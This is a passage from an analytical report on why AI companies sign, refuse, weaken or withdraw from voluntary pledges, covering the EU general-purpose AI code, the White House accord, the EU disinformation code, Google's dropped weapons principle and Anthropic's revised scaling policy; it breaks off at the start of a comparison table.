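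The accord looks most like a convenient exchange. Trump wanted to show that he had dealt with a frightening problem without regulating, the companies wanted to be seen dealing with it, and neither had to force the other. For at least some of the companies this amounts to forestalling regulation, though Trump wanted to avoid a law as much as they did. Segerson and Miceli's model assumes a regulator who would gain from legislation and gives it up in return for a stricter pledge. A president who opposes legislation has no such gain to give up and no reason to demand a pledge longer than one page.

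Some companies may have signed to influence the wording of a later federal law. Cruz wants such a law to override state rules, as the Senate draft would, and a company that must deal with many states may prefer one moderate federal standard to none. It would then make sense to sign a mild pledge, help write the minimum standards and offer them to Congress as a ready-made text. Meta fits this explanation best, since it reportedly drafted the accord and had refused to sign the EU's code. But it may have drafted the pledge only to make sure the terms were acceptable to it.

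Belief in the aim is the hardest motive to judge because the pledge's text is so weak. Someone who believed that AI was dangerous would have wanted much more, and Amodei said as much. He may have signed because a small step was the only one on offer, or because his company wanted to reassure an investor, a president and the public. He could have had all of these reasons at once.

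## Case evidence: full, partial and refused signatures of the EU code for general-purpose AI

Any company that provides a general-purpose AI model, or may do so later, can sign the EU code by sending a form to the European Commission, so a missing invitation can't explain why a company didn't sign. Every company could read the same final text from 10 July 2025, and the AI Act's duties bind a company whether or not it signs. A company could also sign only some chapters, so its choice can show which promises it objected to.

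The comparison is imperfect because companies had some influence over the text. Independent experts wrote it, but they took comments from industry and went through three drafts before the final version. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that this version came out after the planned date in May. A company that had won the changes it wanted had more reason to sign.

### The three chapters

The code contains 40 measures, according to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025). The transparency chapter centres on a form in which a company documents its model, including how it obtained the training data and how much energy the training used.

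The copyright chapter's five measures help a company meet its duty to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Under one measure, a company promises that its crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for training, will detect and respect the notices by which owners reserve their rights. *Final AI Code of Practice published by European Commission*, from NEMO, a network of museum organisations, explains that earlier drafts asked mostly for "best" or "reasonable" efforts on copyright, whereas the final version asks for firm commitments. Firm wording makes signing riskier for a company that isn't sure it can comply.

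The safety and security chapter matters only to the few companies whose models could pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The chapter also covers how a company is managed internally. Under one commitment, described in the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a company must decide who oversees each risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that it is going well. It must also give these people enough money, staff and computing power.

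### What a signature earns

The European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. In its answers to companies' questions, it says more specifically that for companies that adhere to the code, it "will focus its enforcement activities on monitoring their adherence to the code". A company that opts out of a chapter loses this benefit for the duties that chapter covers.

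Companies that don't adhere to the code have to report what they do instead and explain why it satisfies the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares their measures with the code's. They may also face "a larger number of requests for information" and more requests for access to their models, because the Commission's AI Office will know less about them.

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies that break the rules up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Act requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under a code when setting a fine, but doesn't specify how much they should count. When the first companies signed, Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial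 signatories released* that signatories could expect smaller fines and less scrutiny.

Even a small reduction in the risk of a fine could be worth a lot to a large company. Meta's revenue was about $165 billion in 2024, so the maximum fine of 3% of revenue would have been about $5 billion. If signing made that fine one percentage point less likely, it would have saved Meta about $50 million on average.

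The exclusive benefits were smaller at first. The law firm Jones Day (2025) explains that nobody could face these fines before August 2026, and that models already on the EU market by 2 August 2025 are safe from them until August 2027. Signatories therefore had no special immunity in the first year, but the AI Office promised to treat them as acting in good faith if they hadn't yet put every measure in place.

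Signing the code carries less risk than joining many of the environmental programmes did. A company can withdraw at any time, and if the AI Office updates the code, it will invite signatories to sign the new version. This addresses companies' fear that a sponsor will tighten the standard after they join.

A company deciding whether to sign is comparing two ways of obeying the same law. Suppose following the safety chapter would cost it 10, while using its own methods would cost 8, plus 3 for the gap analysis and extra questions. Signing that chapter saves it 1. If the copyright chapter would cost it 15, because the company thinks the chapter demands more than the law does, and its own methods would cost 11 in all, it saves 4 by leaving that chapter out. Both savings are the same whether or not its rivals sign.

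### Companies that signed in full

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. Google, however, wrote in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final text was better than the first draft but that it was still concerned that the Act and the code "risk slowing Europe's development and deployment of AI". It objected in particular to departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals and requirements that could expose trade secrets.

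Google's complaints largely match those of the companies that refused, so disliking the text doesn't explain who signed. Google must have thought that the benefits outweighed the faults it listed, or that it could press for changes more effectively as a signatory. It promised to work with the AI Office and to be "an active voice" for pro-innovation policy.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI saw the code as a practical way to meet EU rules and expand in Europe. A year later, just before the Commission's powers took effect, OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency work matched the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave a different reason before his company signed. He welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry, in remarks carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

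Signatories have since got more of that engagement through a taskforce they set up, chaired by the AI Office, to work out how to apply the code consistently. Its members can therefore influence what vague commitments come to mean in practice, an opportunity non-signatories don't have.

### What xAI and Meta said

xAI signed the safety and security chapter on the grounds that it "supports AI safety". In a statement quoted in The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), it called other requirements in the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an "over-reach". It gave no separate reason for rejecting the transparency chapter.

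Meta refused to sign any of the code's three chapters. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Euronews (2025) reported. He also said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". According to TipRanks, he cited a letter in which 44 large European businesses, including Airbus and Siemens, asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock".

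### Chinese developers

TechInformed noted that the first list of signatories included no companies based in China. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were still missing in September 2026. Any provider can sign the code, so their absence is clearer evidence of a choice, or at least a lack of interest, than their absence from a White House pledge.

The Chinese developer Zhipu was among the first signatories of the Seoul pledge in 2024, so a general reluctance to sign foreign pledges doesn't fully explain why Chinese developers haven't signed the EU code. The Seoul pledge let each company write its own safety protocol, whereas the EU code would give a foreign regulator a detailed standard for judging a company's work.

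The regulator's trust may also be worth less to these developers. Many people in Europe download Chinese models and run them on their own computers, which brings the developers little or no revenue. Italy's data protection regulator had already ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025. These are possible reasons, but the companies have not given them.

### After enforcement began

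No major developer changed its choice when enforcement began in August 2026. The European Commission's list of signatories had the same names on 9 September as on 1 August. If Meta or xAI had refused only because the Commission couldn't yet fine them, they would have had reason to reconsider in August.

An earlier version of the European Commission's list had 28 full signatories. Eight of them, including smaller signatories such as Lawise and Cyber Institute, no longer appear, and AI Studio Delta has joined. The Commission gives no reason for the changes. Some of the eight may never have provided a general-purpose model. If so, they had no duties for the code to simplify and may have signed for the publicity.

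Signing the code hasn't stopped the Commission from questioning the largest companies. In November 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed the code in full, for more information about recent safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. Signing may still have helped them, because a company that hadn't signed might have faced tougher questions after the same incidents.

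### Which explanations fit

The hope of forestalling regulation can't explain why companies signed, because signing could not stop or delay the Act's duties for general-purpose models. The Act had been in force since August 2024, and those duties began on 2 August 2025, three weeks after the code came out.

Legal certainty is a better explanation, because it is a club good that only signatories get. The timing also fits, since the early signatories that Kroet counted had joined by 1 August, the day before the duties began. But the Commission had asked companies to sign by then, so the timing may partly reflect its deadline.

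Companies may also have signed because they already did much of what the code requires. The leading developers had published safety protocols before July 2025, so the safety chapter required less new work from them. But Meta had also published one, and could have signed that chapter alone, as xAI did. Existing practice therefore doesn't explain why the other companies signed and Meta didn't.

Google's and Microsoft's statements are consistent with a hope of shaping the rules. It is hard to tell how much this mattered compared with the desire for legal certainty, because signing brings both a seat on the taskforce and an easier way to show compliance.

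Bertuzzi reports that the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The Commission did make refusal less comfortable by warning of extra questions and requests for access. But Meta refused and xAI signed only one of the three chapters, so a large company could withstand the pressure.

### Why legal certainty was worth less to Meta

Kaplan claims that the code creates uncertainty, while the Commission presents it as a way to resolve uncertainty. Paul, Weiss quotes the Commission's description of the code as guidance that helps companies meet existing duties "without creating new ones". Both sides can be partly right. The Act requires a copyright policy but leaves much of its content open. The code sets out one acceptable version, so a company that signs gives up the chance to argue that a less demanding policy would also be legal.

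The code can also be hard to interpret. Fifteen months after it came out, the Commission published its report on the commitment about responsibility for risk, partly because one of the measures needed clarification. Signatories had to promise to follow that measure before the guidance existed. But a company that doesn't sign has to interpret the Act itself, which is vaguer still.

Google and Microsoft faced the same text as Meta, so uncertainty alone can't explain Meta's decision not to sign. A large legal department would make it easier to show compliance without the code, but Google and Microsoft also have plenty of lawyers, so this can't explain the decision either.

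Meta could expect less commercial benefit from signing the code than companies that sell access to AI models. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell access through their cloud businesses, and OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their own models. Their European business customers also have duties under the Act and may ask whether a model's supplier follows the code. Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, and few advertisers would choose another social network because Meta hadn't signed. This is an inference from the companies' businesses, and Meta has not given it as a reason for not signing.

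Refusing to sign may also have been a way to campaign against the law. If every leading developer had signed, the Commission could have pointed to the list as proof that the rules were workable. Meta's refusal of the whole code supports this reading, because a company that objected only to particular measures could have signed the chapters that didn't contain them. So does Kaplan's reference to the "Stop the Clock" letter.

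The campaign for delay has had some success. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed its rules for certain high-risk AI systems until December 2027, and for those built into regulated products until August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models went ahead. Meta's refusal had at most a small influence on the postponement. But the refusal shows that companies can still hope to weaken a law after it has passed, and that they may do so by staying out of a pledge instead of joining one.

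By the end of July 2026, Meta had signed the EU's other AI code, on labelling AI-generated content. In *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*, De Biase (2026) concludes that Meta had opposed European standards on ideological grounds but had come to see that the EU's approach was intelligent.

A less generous explanation is that Meta, which runs Facebook and Instagram in every EU country, could benefit a good deal from avoiding a series of national disputes. The European Commission warns that if a company doesn't sign the labelling code, different national authorities will each assess its methods. A company that doesn't sign the code for general-purpose models has to satisfy only the AI Office. Meta had also been labelling AI-generated images since 2024, which would have made the promise easier to keep.

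### Why xAI refused the copyright chapter

xAI accepted the chapter that asks the most of a leading developer and rejected the two that apply to everyone. A company that simply wanted to avoid work would have been more likely to do the opposite, since the transparency chapter is largely a form to fill in. The objection was probably to what the chapters cover.

The copyright chapter may have been unusually burdensome for xAI. The company was founded in 2023, years after Google and OpenAI, and had to gather training data quickly to catch up. Respecting every copyright owner's notice would leave it less to train on. It also had fewer agreements with publishers than OpenAI, which had been paying news organisations for their articles since 2023, so it would lose more by promising not to take material without permission.

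Musk's convictions may have played a part. In April 2025 Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, called for abolishing all intellectual property law, and Musk replied "I agree". His company's complaint about "over-reach" is consistent with that view, but the view also suits a company that needs data.

The documentation form may have put xAI off for a related reason, since companies must state on it where their training data came from. But the Act requires even companies that don't sign to provide similar information and publish a summary of their training content. By rejecting the two chapters, xAI avoided committing to a particular way of meeting its duties, but it still has to meet them.

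### The EU code and the White House accord compared

The table shows how major developers responded to the general-purpose AI code, the labelling code and the White House accord. It uses the European Commission's list from September 2026 for the general-purpose AI code and its list from 18 November 2026 for the labelling code.

| Company | EU code for general-purpose AI | EU labelling code | White House accord, September 2026 |
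|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All chapters | Signed | Signed |
| Google | All chapters | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | All chapters | Signed | Signed |
| Microsoft | All chapters | Signed | Not signed |
| Mistral | All chapters | Signed | Not signed |
| Amazon | All chapters | Not signed | Not signed |
| xAI | Safety and security only | Not signed | Signed |
| Meta | Refused | Signed | Signed |
| Nvidia | Not signed | Not signed | Signed |
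| Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek | Not signed | Not signed | Not signed |

Companies evidently judge each pledge separately. Microsoft and Amazon signed the EU code, which rewards each signatory separately, but stayed out of the accord, which offers no such reward. This fits the idea that they were free riding on the accord. Nvidia joined the accord but didn't sign the code. It publishes AI models, but it is mainly a chip company, so it has less use for the easier way the code offers to show that a model complies.

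xAI's choices are easy to reconcile. The accord has nothing on copyright. xAI therefore made promises about safety to both governments and declined to make the EU's promises about copyright and transparency. Its conduct would look the same if it believed in AI safety or if it merely found safety promises cheaper to keep.

Meta rejected the safety chapter of the EU code and then signed a safety pledge in Washington, so subject matter can't explain its choices. The Washington accord asked for much less. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism in it. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) points out that the same companies risk fines in Europe. If reports that Zuckerberg drafted the accord are right, Meta also chose its own terms.

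The two pledges also differed in how they could affect future law. Meta's signature couldn't remove its duties in Europe, but in the United States a pledge might make a federal law less likely or milder. A company that signs mainly to forestall or shape law would refuse the EU code and sign the accord, as Meta did. A company that just wanted the least demanding pledge available would have done the same, so Meta's choices support the forestalling explanation but don't prove it.

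Meta and xAI may also have wanted to please the president. His administration had criticised the EU code and sponsored the accord, and Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, depends heavily on federal contracts. But Microsoft and Amazon also do a lot of business with the federal government, and they took the opposite position on both pledges.

The 14 months between the two decisions complicate the comparison, because the hacking incidents of 2026 gave every developer a new reason to promise safety. The code has no closing date, so Meta could have responded by signing the EU's safety chapter as well, but it was still not on the list in September, weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The AI Office must review the code at least every two years, which will provide a better test. If xAI signed a softened copyright chapter, cost would look like the main obstacle. If Meta rejected even a milder text, its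 objection would look more like opposition to the law behind the code.

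## Case evidence: companies that withdrew from pledges or weakened them

Meta refused to sign the EU's code for general-purpose AI, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Other companies have signed pledges and later withdrawn from them or weakened them, and the timing of those changes is evidence about why they joined.

### When a company should want to leave

A company that signed a pledge to forestall a law should lose interest once the threat fades, because the pledge still restricts it but there is no longer a law to prevent. It may also leave when the law arrives, since the pledge has then failed in its purpose and any promise that goes further than the law only gives regulators one more thing to hold against the company. A company that expects the law to reward signatories, however, has reason to stay.

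If competitors drop a pledge that slows everyone down, a company that keeps it can fall behind. A company that signed to impress its staff or advertisers loses its reason to continue once they stop caring or can no longer do much about a withdrawal. Leaders who believed in the aim are likely to give up the pledge only if they conclude that it no longer serves that aim, though a new owner may never have believed in the aim.

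Companies can withdraw from a pledge openly, but that attracts press coverage. They can instead remain members and drop individual commitments, or revise the pledge if they wrote it themselves. The least visible option is to stay on the list of signatories and stop doing what the pledge requires.

Whether a company withdraws from a pledge or quietly ignores it depends partly on whether anyone checks compliance. Suppose a promised measure would cost a company more than the goodwill from the promise is worth. While nobody checks, the company does best to ignore the measure and keep the goodwill. Once auditors arrive, complying would leave it worse off than withdrawing, so it drops the commitment. Stricter checks can therefore set off a wave of formal withdrawals, even if the companies' conduct hardly changes.

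### The EU's disinformation code and Twitter's exit

The EU launched its Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018, and Facebook, Google and Twitter were among the first to sign. The European Commission later asked for stronger commitments, and a new version followed in 2022. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* counts 44 commitments in the new version, divided into 128 measures. They range from cutting off advertising money for disinformation to working with fact-checkers. Each company chooses which measures to accept.

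According to its preamble, the 2022 version was intended to become a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Companies therefore knew when they signed that their promises might gain legal weight.

Twitter left the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation in May 2023, seven months after Elon Musk bought the company and three months before the Digital Services Act (DSA) began to apply to the largest platforms. The approach of the law doesn't by itself explain the exit, though the timing fits, because Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok faced the same law and stayed. Unlike them, Twitter had a new owner, who objected to much content moderation and had dismissed many of the people who did it. The company was still subject to the DSA after leaving, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined it, by then renamed X, €120 million for breaking the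 act's transparency rules.

### Commitments dropped before the audits began

The code became part of the DSA system on 1 July 2025. Independent auditors now check every year whether the largest platforms keep the commitments they have accepted. If a finding is negative, the company has a month to act on the resulting recommendations. In return, keeping the commitments counts as a way of reducing the risks that platforms must address under the DSA. A company that declines a commitment has to show that its own methods work at least as well.

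Before the change, the companies stated again which measures they accepted, and the Commission published their answers on 22 January 2025. The table adds up Democracy Reporting International's counts for each company's services, so a measure that both Facebook and Instagram dropped counts twice.

| Company | Measures accepted in 2022 | Measures accepted in 2025 | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (Bing, LinkedIn, advertising) | 223 | 101 | 122 (55%) |
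| Google (Search, YouTube, advertising) | 216 | 155 | 61 (28%) |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 | 42 (37%) |
| Meta (Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger) | 292 | 253 | 39 (13%) |
| Total | 845 | 581 | 264 (31%) |

The overall fall of 31% understates the cuts because more than half of the surviving measures concern the running of the code itself, such as filing reports and attending its taskforce. The other measures fell by about 44%. Fact-checking measures were cut most. In Democracy Reporting International's *Analysis of CoP Commitments* (2025), an earlier version of the count, they fell from 73 to 26. Google and Microsoft dropped all of theirs.

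Microsoft's LinkedIn said that the fact-checking measures were disproportionate to its risks. Yet in its 2024 risk assessment, it had rated the risk from election misinformation as high and listed outside fact-checkers among its remedies. LinkedIn also dropped commitments on media literacy and safe design, citing "auditing challenges" and overly vague terms. This suggests that it dropped them because of the audits. Democracy Reporting International, a signatory since 2023, replies that the code's commitments come with specific indicators and should be easier to audit than the DSA's general duties.

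Some of the cuts have more innocent explanations. Google and TikTok dropped every measure on political advertising, saying they don't allow it. But a ban has to be enforced, and political actors got around TikTok's during Romania's elections. All the companies also abandoned a promise to fund an independent body to vet researchers who want data, a job that the DSA gives largely to national regulators.

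American politics may also have played a part, though probably not the main one. On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, and Donald Trump took office two days before the Commission published the new lists. If the companies had mainly wanted to please Trump, Meta should have cut the most. It cut the least and kept nearly all its fact-checking measures, saying that these measures covered its current practices in the EU and that it would keep them under review.

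The approaching audits explain this better, since a company can safely keep a promise that describes what it already does. The EFCSN, a network of European fact-checkers, found in *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) that some platforms which had ignored commitments for years were now formally abandoning them while still presenting themselves as signatories. Fact-checkers have a financial interest in these commitments, but this sequence is what we would expect before an audit.

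TikTok kept some fact-checking measures only on condition that similar services did the same, so a withdrawal by Meta could release TikTok from them as well.

No platform in the table left the code altogether. The European Commission says that the code gained its new status at the signatories' request, so they presumably wanted the legal benefit for the commitments they retained. EFCSN (2025) objects to platforms choosing which commitments to keep, and argues that they should either accept the fact-checking commitments or give up the protection the code offers under the DSA. The Commission has limited means of insisting on this, and an EU official told Kroet that it "cannot force them to stay in".

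The new status doesn't seem to have given fact-checkers much influence. *Accountability in name only* (2026), which surveyed fact-checkers in 21 EU countries, found that they remained peripheral and knew little about how their work affected platforms' decisions. The code can still attract members that risk little by joining. Torrente announced in *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA* (2026) that the French climate-information group QuotaClimat had joined in October 2026 at the Commission's invitation.

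### Google's promise on weapons and surveillance

Google published its AI principles in 2018 to calm its staff after thousands of them protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. It also let the Maven contract lapse. The principles listed four "applications we will not pursue", including weapons, surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" and technologies likely to cause overall harm.

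The promise had some effect. Later that year Google stopped bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles. It also said it lacked some required certifications, so it might not have won the contract even without the principles.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed its list of AI applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons. According to the Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025), the new text instead promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". Outsiders will find it much harder to establish whether Google's oversight was appropriate than whether it had built a weapon.

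Google justified the change in a blog post by saying that "democracies should lead in AI development" (quoted in Love, Solon and Alba, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, 2025). The company may have sincerely changed its mind after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and China's progress in AI. EPIC, an American privacy group, argues in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025) that Google replaced a commitment with vague language that leaves it free to pursue military and surveillance work.

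Google got some bad press for the change. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came just weeks after the company's chief executive had attended Trump's inauguration. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell about 7% the day after the change, but Alphabet had also just published disappointing cloud results. In April the *Financial Times* reported that about 300 staff at Google DeepMind in London were trying to join a union, partly because of the dropped promise, which was a much smaller protest than the one in 2018.

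Employees' weaker influence and the behaviour of rivals fit this case best. In 2018 Google had feared losing engineers who were hard to replace, but in 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees after protests over a contract with the Israeli government. Its competitors were meanwhile free to sell to the military. *Google revises AI principles lifting ban on weapons and surveillance applications* notes that the promise had set Google apart from Amazon and Microsoft, and OpenAI had dropped its own general ban on military uses in January 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The threat of regulation explains little, since no American law against military AI was close to passing in 2018 or in 2025.

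### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set thresholds of dangerous ability, such as helping people with basic scientific training make biological weapons, and matched each with safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes this as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic would pause training if a model became too capable for the company's security.

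A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding safeguards are now in the second group, and Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained, or if all its competitors can make such a case and Anthropic has yet to match them. It also promises regular reports on the risks of its models and a published list of safety goals that it describes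 as "not hard commitments".

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement: tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might find the strictest safeguards impossible to implement. The company added in the policy itself that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

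Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, put more weight on flaws in the old design. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. The policy would then have required protection against state-backed attackers, which he thought impossible in that time without pausing, perhaps for years. He felt that staff were under "an enormous amount of pressure" to judge that models were still below the thresholds, though he doesn't think they made unreasonable calls.

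Critics replied that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was binding. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a senior employee, Evan Hubinger, who had told a sceptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz and Habryka still thought it was better to abandon an unworkable promise openly than to break it silently.

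Other outsiders were more sympathetic. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. But they had already doubted that the company would ever pause, and they note that it lowered none of its existing safeguards.

The visible damage was mostly a loss of trust. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* shows that the news reached well beyond the specialist press, but no large customer is known to have left because of it. Companies that buy a model to write software had little reason to value a promise to pause work on better models.

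Competition is a plausible motive, though no rival had broken a shared promise. Anthropic concedes in the new policy that a situation in which one developer pauses while reckless ones race ahead "has not yet arisen". The more immediate change was in how hard the policy was to follow. For two years it had required safeguards that Anthropic could manage. In May 2025, the month the company first put its security standard into effect, it also narrowed that standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. By 2026 the company faced a next stage of requirements that could stop it from training new models at all.

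The fading prospect of regulation mattered too, but not in the way the forestalling model describes. In that model, a company that signs to prevent a law can relax when the law becomes unlikely. Anthropic says it had hoped its thresholds would help persuade governments to bind every company, and that when they didn't, it couldn't carry the heaviest burdens alone. Both motives lead to the same revision, so we can tell them apart better by whether the company campaigns for the law afterwards. Williams and Freund think Anthropic has taken some steps but has done less than its own argument requires.

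The company may also believe in the aim. Karnofsky argues that the new policy will reduce risk more effectively, and Mowshowitz credits the company with standing its ground in a dispute with the US Department of War. A company can hold to some principles even when doing so hurts it, and still give up a promise that threatens its whole business.

Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026. An April version gave the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports (Anthropic, 2026). That change made the policy somewhat stricter, so not every revision has weakened it.

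Other departures attracted less attention, such as the eight names that disappeared from the list of full signatories to the EU's AI code. None of the six companies that signed the White House accord had publicly left it by early December 2026.

### Whether a right to revise makes companies readier to sign

In theory, a company should be more willing to sign a promise it can later revise, as long as revising doesn't lose it too much trust. Suppose a promise earns a company goodwill worth 5. Keeping the promise will probably cost 2, but there is a one-in-five chance that it will cost 50. A company that could never revise the promise would face an average cost of 11.6 and wouldn't sign. If it can revise when the cost turns out to be 50, and loses 8 in trust by doing so, the average falls to 3.2 and it signs. If it would lose 20 in trust, the average is 5.6 and it doesn't sign.

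Outsiders get less from such a promise because the company will drop it in the one case where keeping it is expensive. Outsiders who understand this should give the company less credit for making the promise. In the example, the company would still sign for any credit above 3.2.

Karnofsky gives some direct evidence that the penalty for revising a pledge affects what companies promise. He says he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" policy in 2023 if he had expected people to treat changes as dishonourable. The disinformation code offers similar evidence. Platforms accepted hundreds of measures in 2022, when they could still reconsider before the audits came, and then dropped almost a third of them. But a right to leave isn't always enough to get a company to join. Meta refused to sign the EU's AI code even though signatories can withdraw at any time.

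Anthropic always had the right to revise its policy, but many people gave it credit as though the policy were fixed. It will find it harder to get such credit again, and other developers that make similar promises may too. A company that wants both flexibility and trust could say in advance what a revision will involve. Anthropic's policy requires board approval and a public record of changes, but it lets the company publish a new version on the day it takes effect. Several months' notice would give staff, customers and legislators time to respond before the old promise lapsed.

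## Legislative histories: when pledges became law and when they did not

Anthropic says it published its safety thresholds partly in the hope that governments would require every developer to follow similar ones. On the stepping-stone view, a pledge can lead to such requirements whether or not its signatories want them.

### How a pledge can lead to a law

A pledge gives legislators wording that companies have already accepted. This leaves legislators less to draft, and a company that signed the pledge will find it awkward to call the same wording unworkable in a bill.

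Lawmakers can also cite signatures as evidence that compliance is possible. Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and many others had agreed to follow the EU's code for general-purpose AI by August 2025. That month, Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, the sponsors of a New York bill on advanced AI called the RAISE Act, argued in the New York State Senate's *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (2025) that this showed the "absurdity" of the case against their bill. The companies had signed to make it easier to comply with European law, and probably didn't expect to help a bill in New York.

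When companies publish what they promised to publish, officials can also see which practices are normal and which companies fall short. Poor performance can help the case for a law as much as good performance. Bores argues in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* that minimum standards are needed because the leading developers failed to meet their voluntary commitments and undercut each other on safety.

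Finally, a pledge can turn companies into supporters of a law that binds their rivals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer spends 10 a year on the safety tests it pledged to run and loses 6 a year in sales to a rival that skips them. A law then requires both companies to run the tests and file reports that cost 2 a year. The developer pays 2 more but regains the 6 in sales, so it gains 4. The rival pays 12 more and loses the 6 in sales it had taken.

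This works only if the careful developer intends to keep testing. If it could drop the tests without harming its reputation, it would save 10 and recover the 6 in sales, much more than the 4 it would gain from the law. A company's support for a bill is therefore some evidence that it expects to keep its promise.

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal examined a similar process between states in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000). They call law hard when it is binding, precise and enforced or interpreted by a third party, and soft when it is weaker in at least one of these respects. Governments can agree on soft law more quickly and learn from it before committing themselves further. Abbott and Snidal think soft law is sometimes a way station to hard law but often preferable in its own right, so governments may never go on to adopt hard law.

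Governments build on only some private standards. In *Private Governance and Public Authority* (2020), Stefan Renckens compared EU policy on organic farming, biofuels, fisheries and fair trade. He argues that the EU's decision to intervene depends on how fragmented the private schemes are and how much domestic producers would gain.

When a government intervenes, it may loosen the standard. American organic farmers had their own rules long before Congress ordered a national standard in 1990. The Department of Agriculture's first draft, in 1997, did not rule out genetic engineering, irradiation or sewage sludge. The department excluded all three only after receiving more than 275,000 public comments.

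### The executive order of 2023

The White House pledge of July 2023 led to binding rules within months, but the rules didn't last. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order that invoked the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute. It required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs, how they protected their model weights and how their models had performed in safety tests.

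Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Wang and colleagues note that the revocation did not undo the companies' earlier commitments.

The order did influence later bills. The pledge had loosely defined its scope as models more powerful than existing ones, whereas the order covered models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations". The same phrase appears in SB 53, the California law on advanced AI, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and had also appeared in SB 1047, an earlier California bill. Such a specific match is good evidence that legislators copied from the order, which was binding, rather than from the pledge, which had no such number.

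### From the Seoul pledge to California's SB 53

The sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 included nearly all the leading American developers, along with Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu from China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists all eight subjects of the 2023 White House pledge in the same order, so some of its wording evidently came from that pledge.

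The Seoul pledge's main addition was a promise that each company would publish a "safety framework focused on severe risks" before a summit in France in February 2025. By December 2025, 20 companies had signed the pledge, but METR counted only 12 that had published such a framework.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The table compares these duties with the Seoul pledge.

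| Subject | Seoul commitments, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 |
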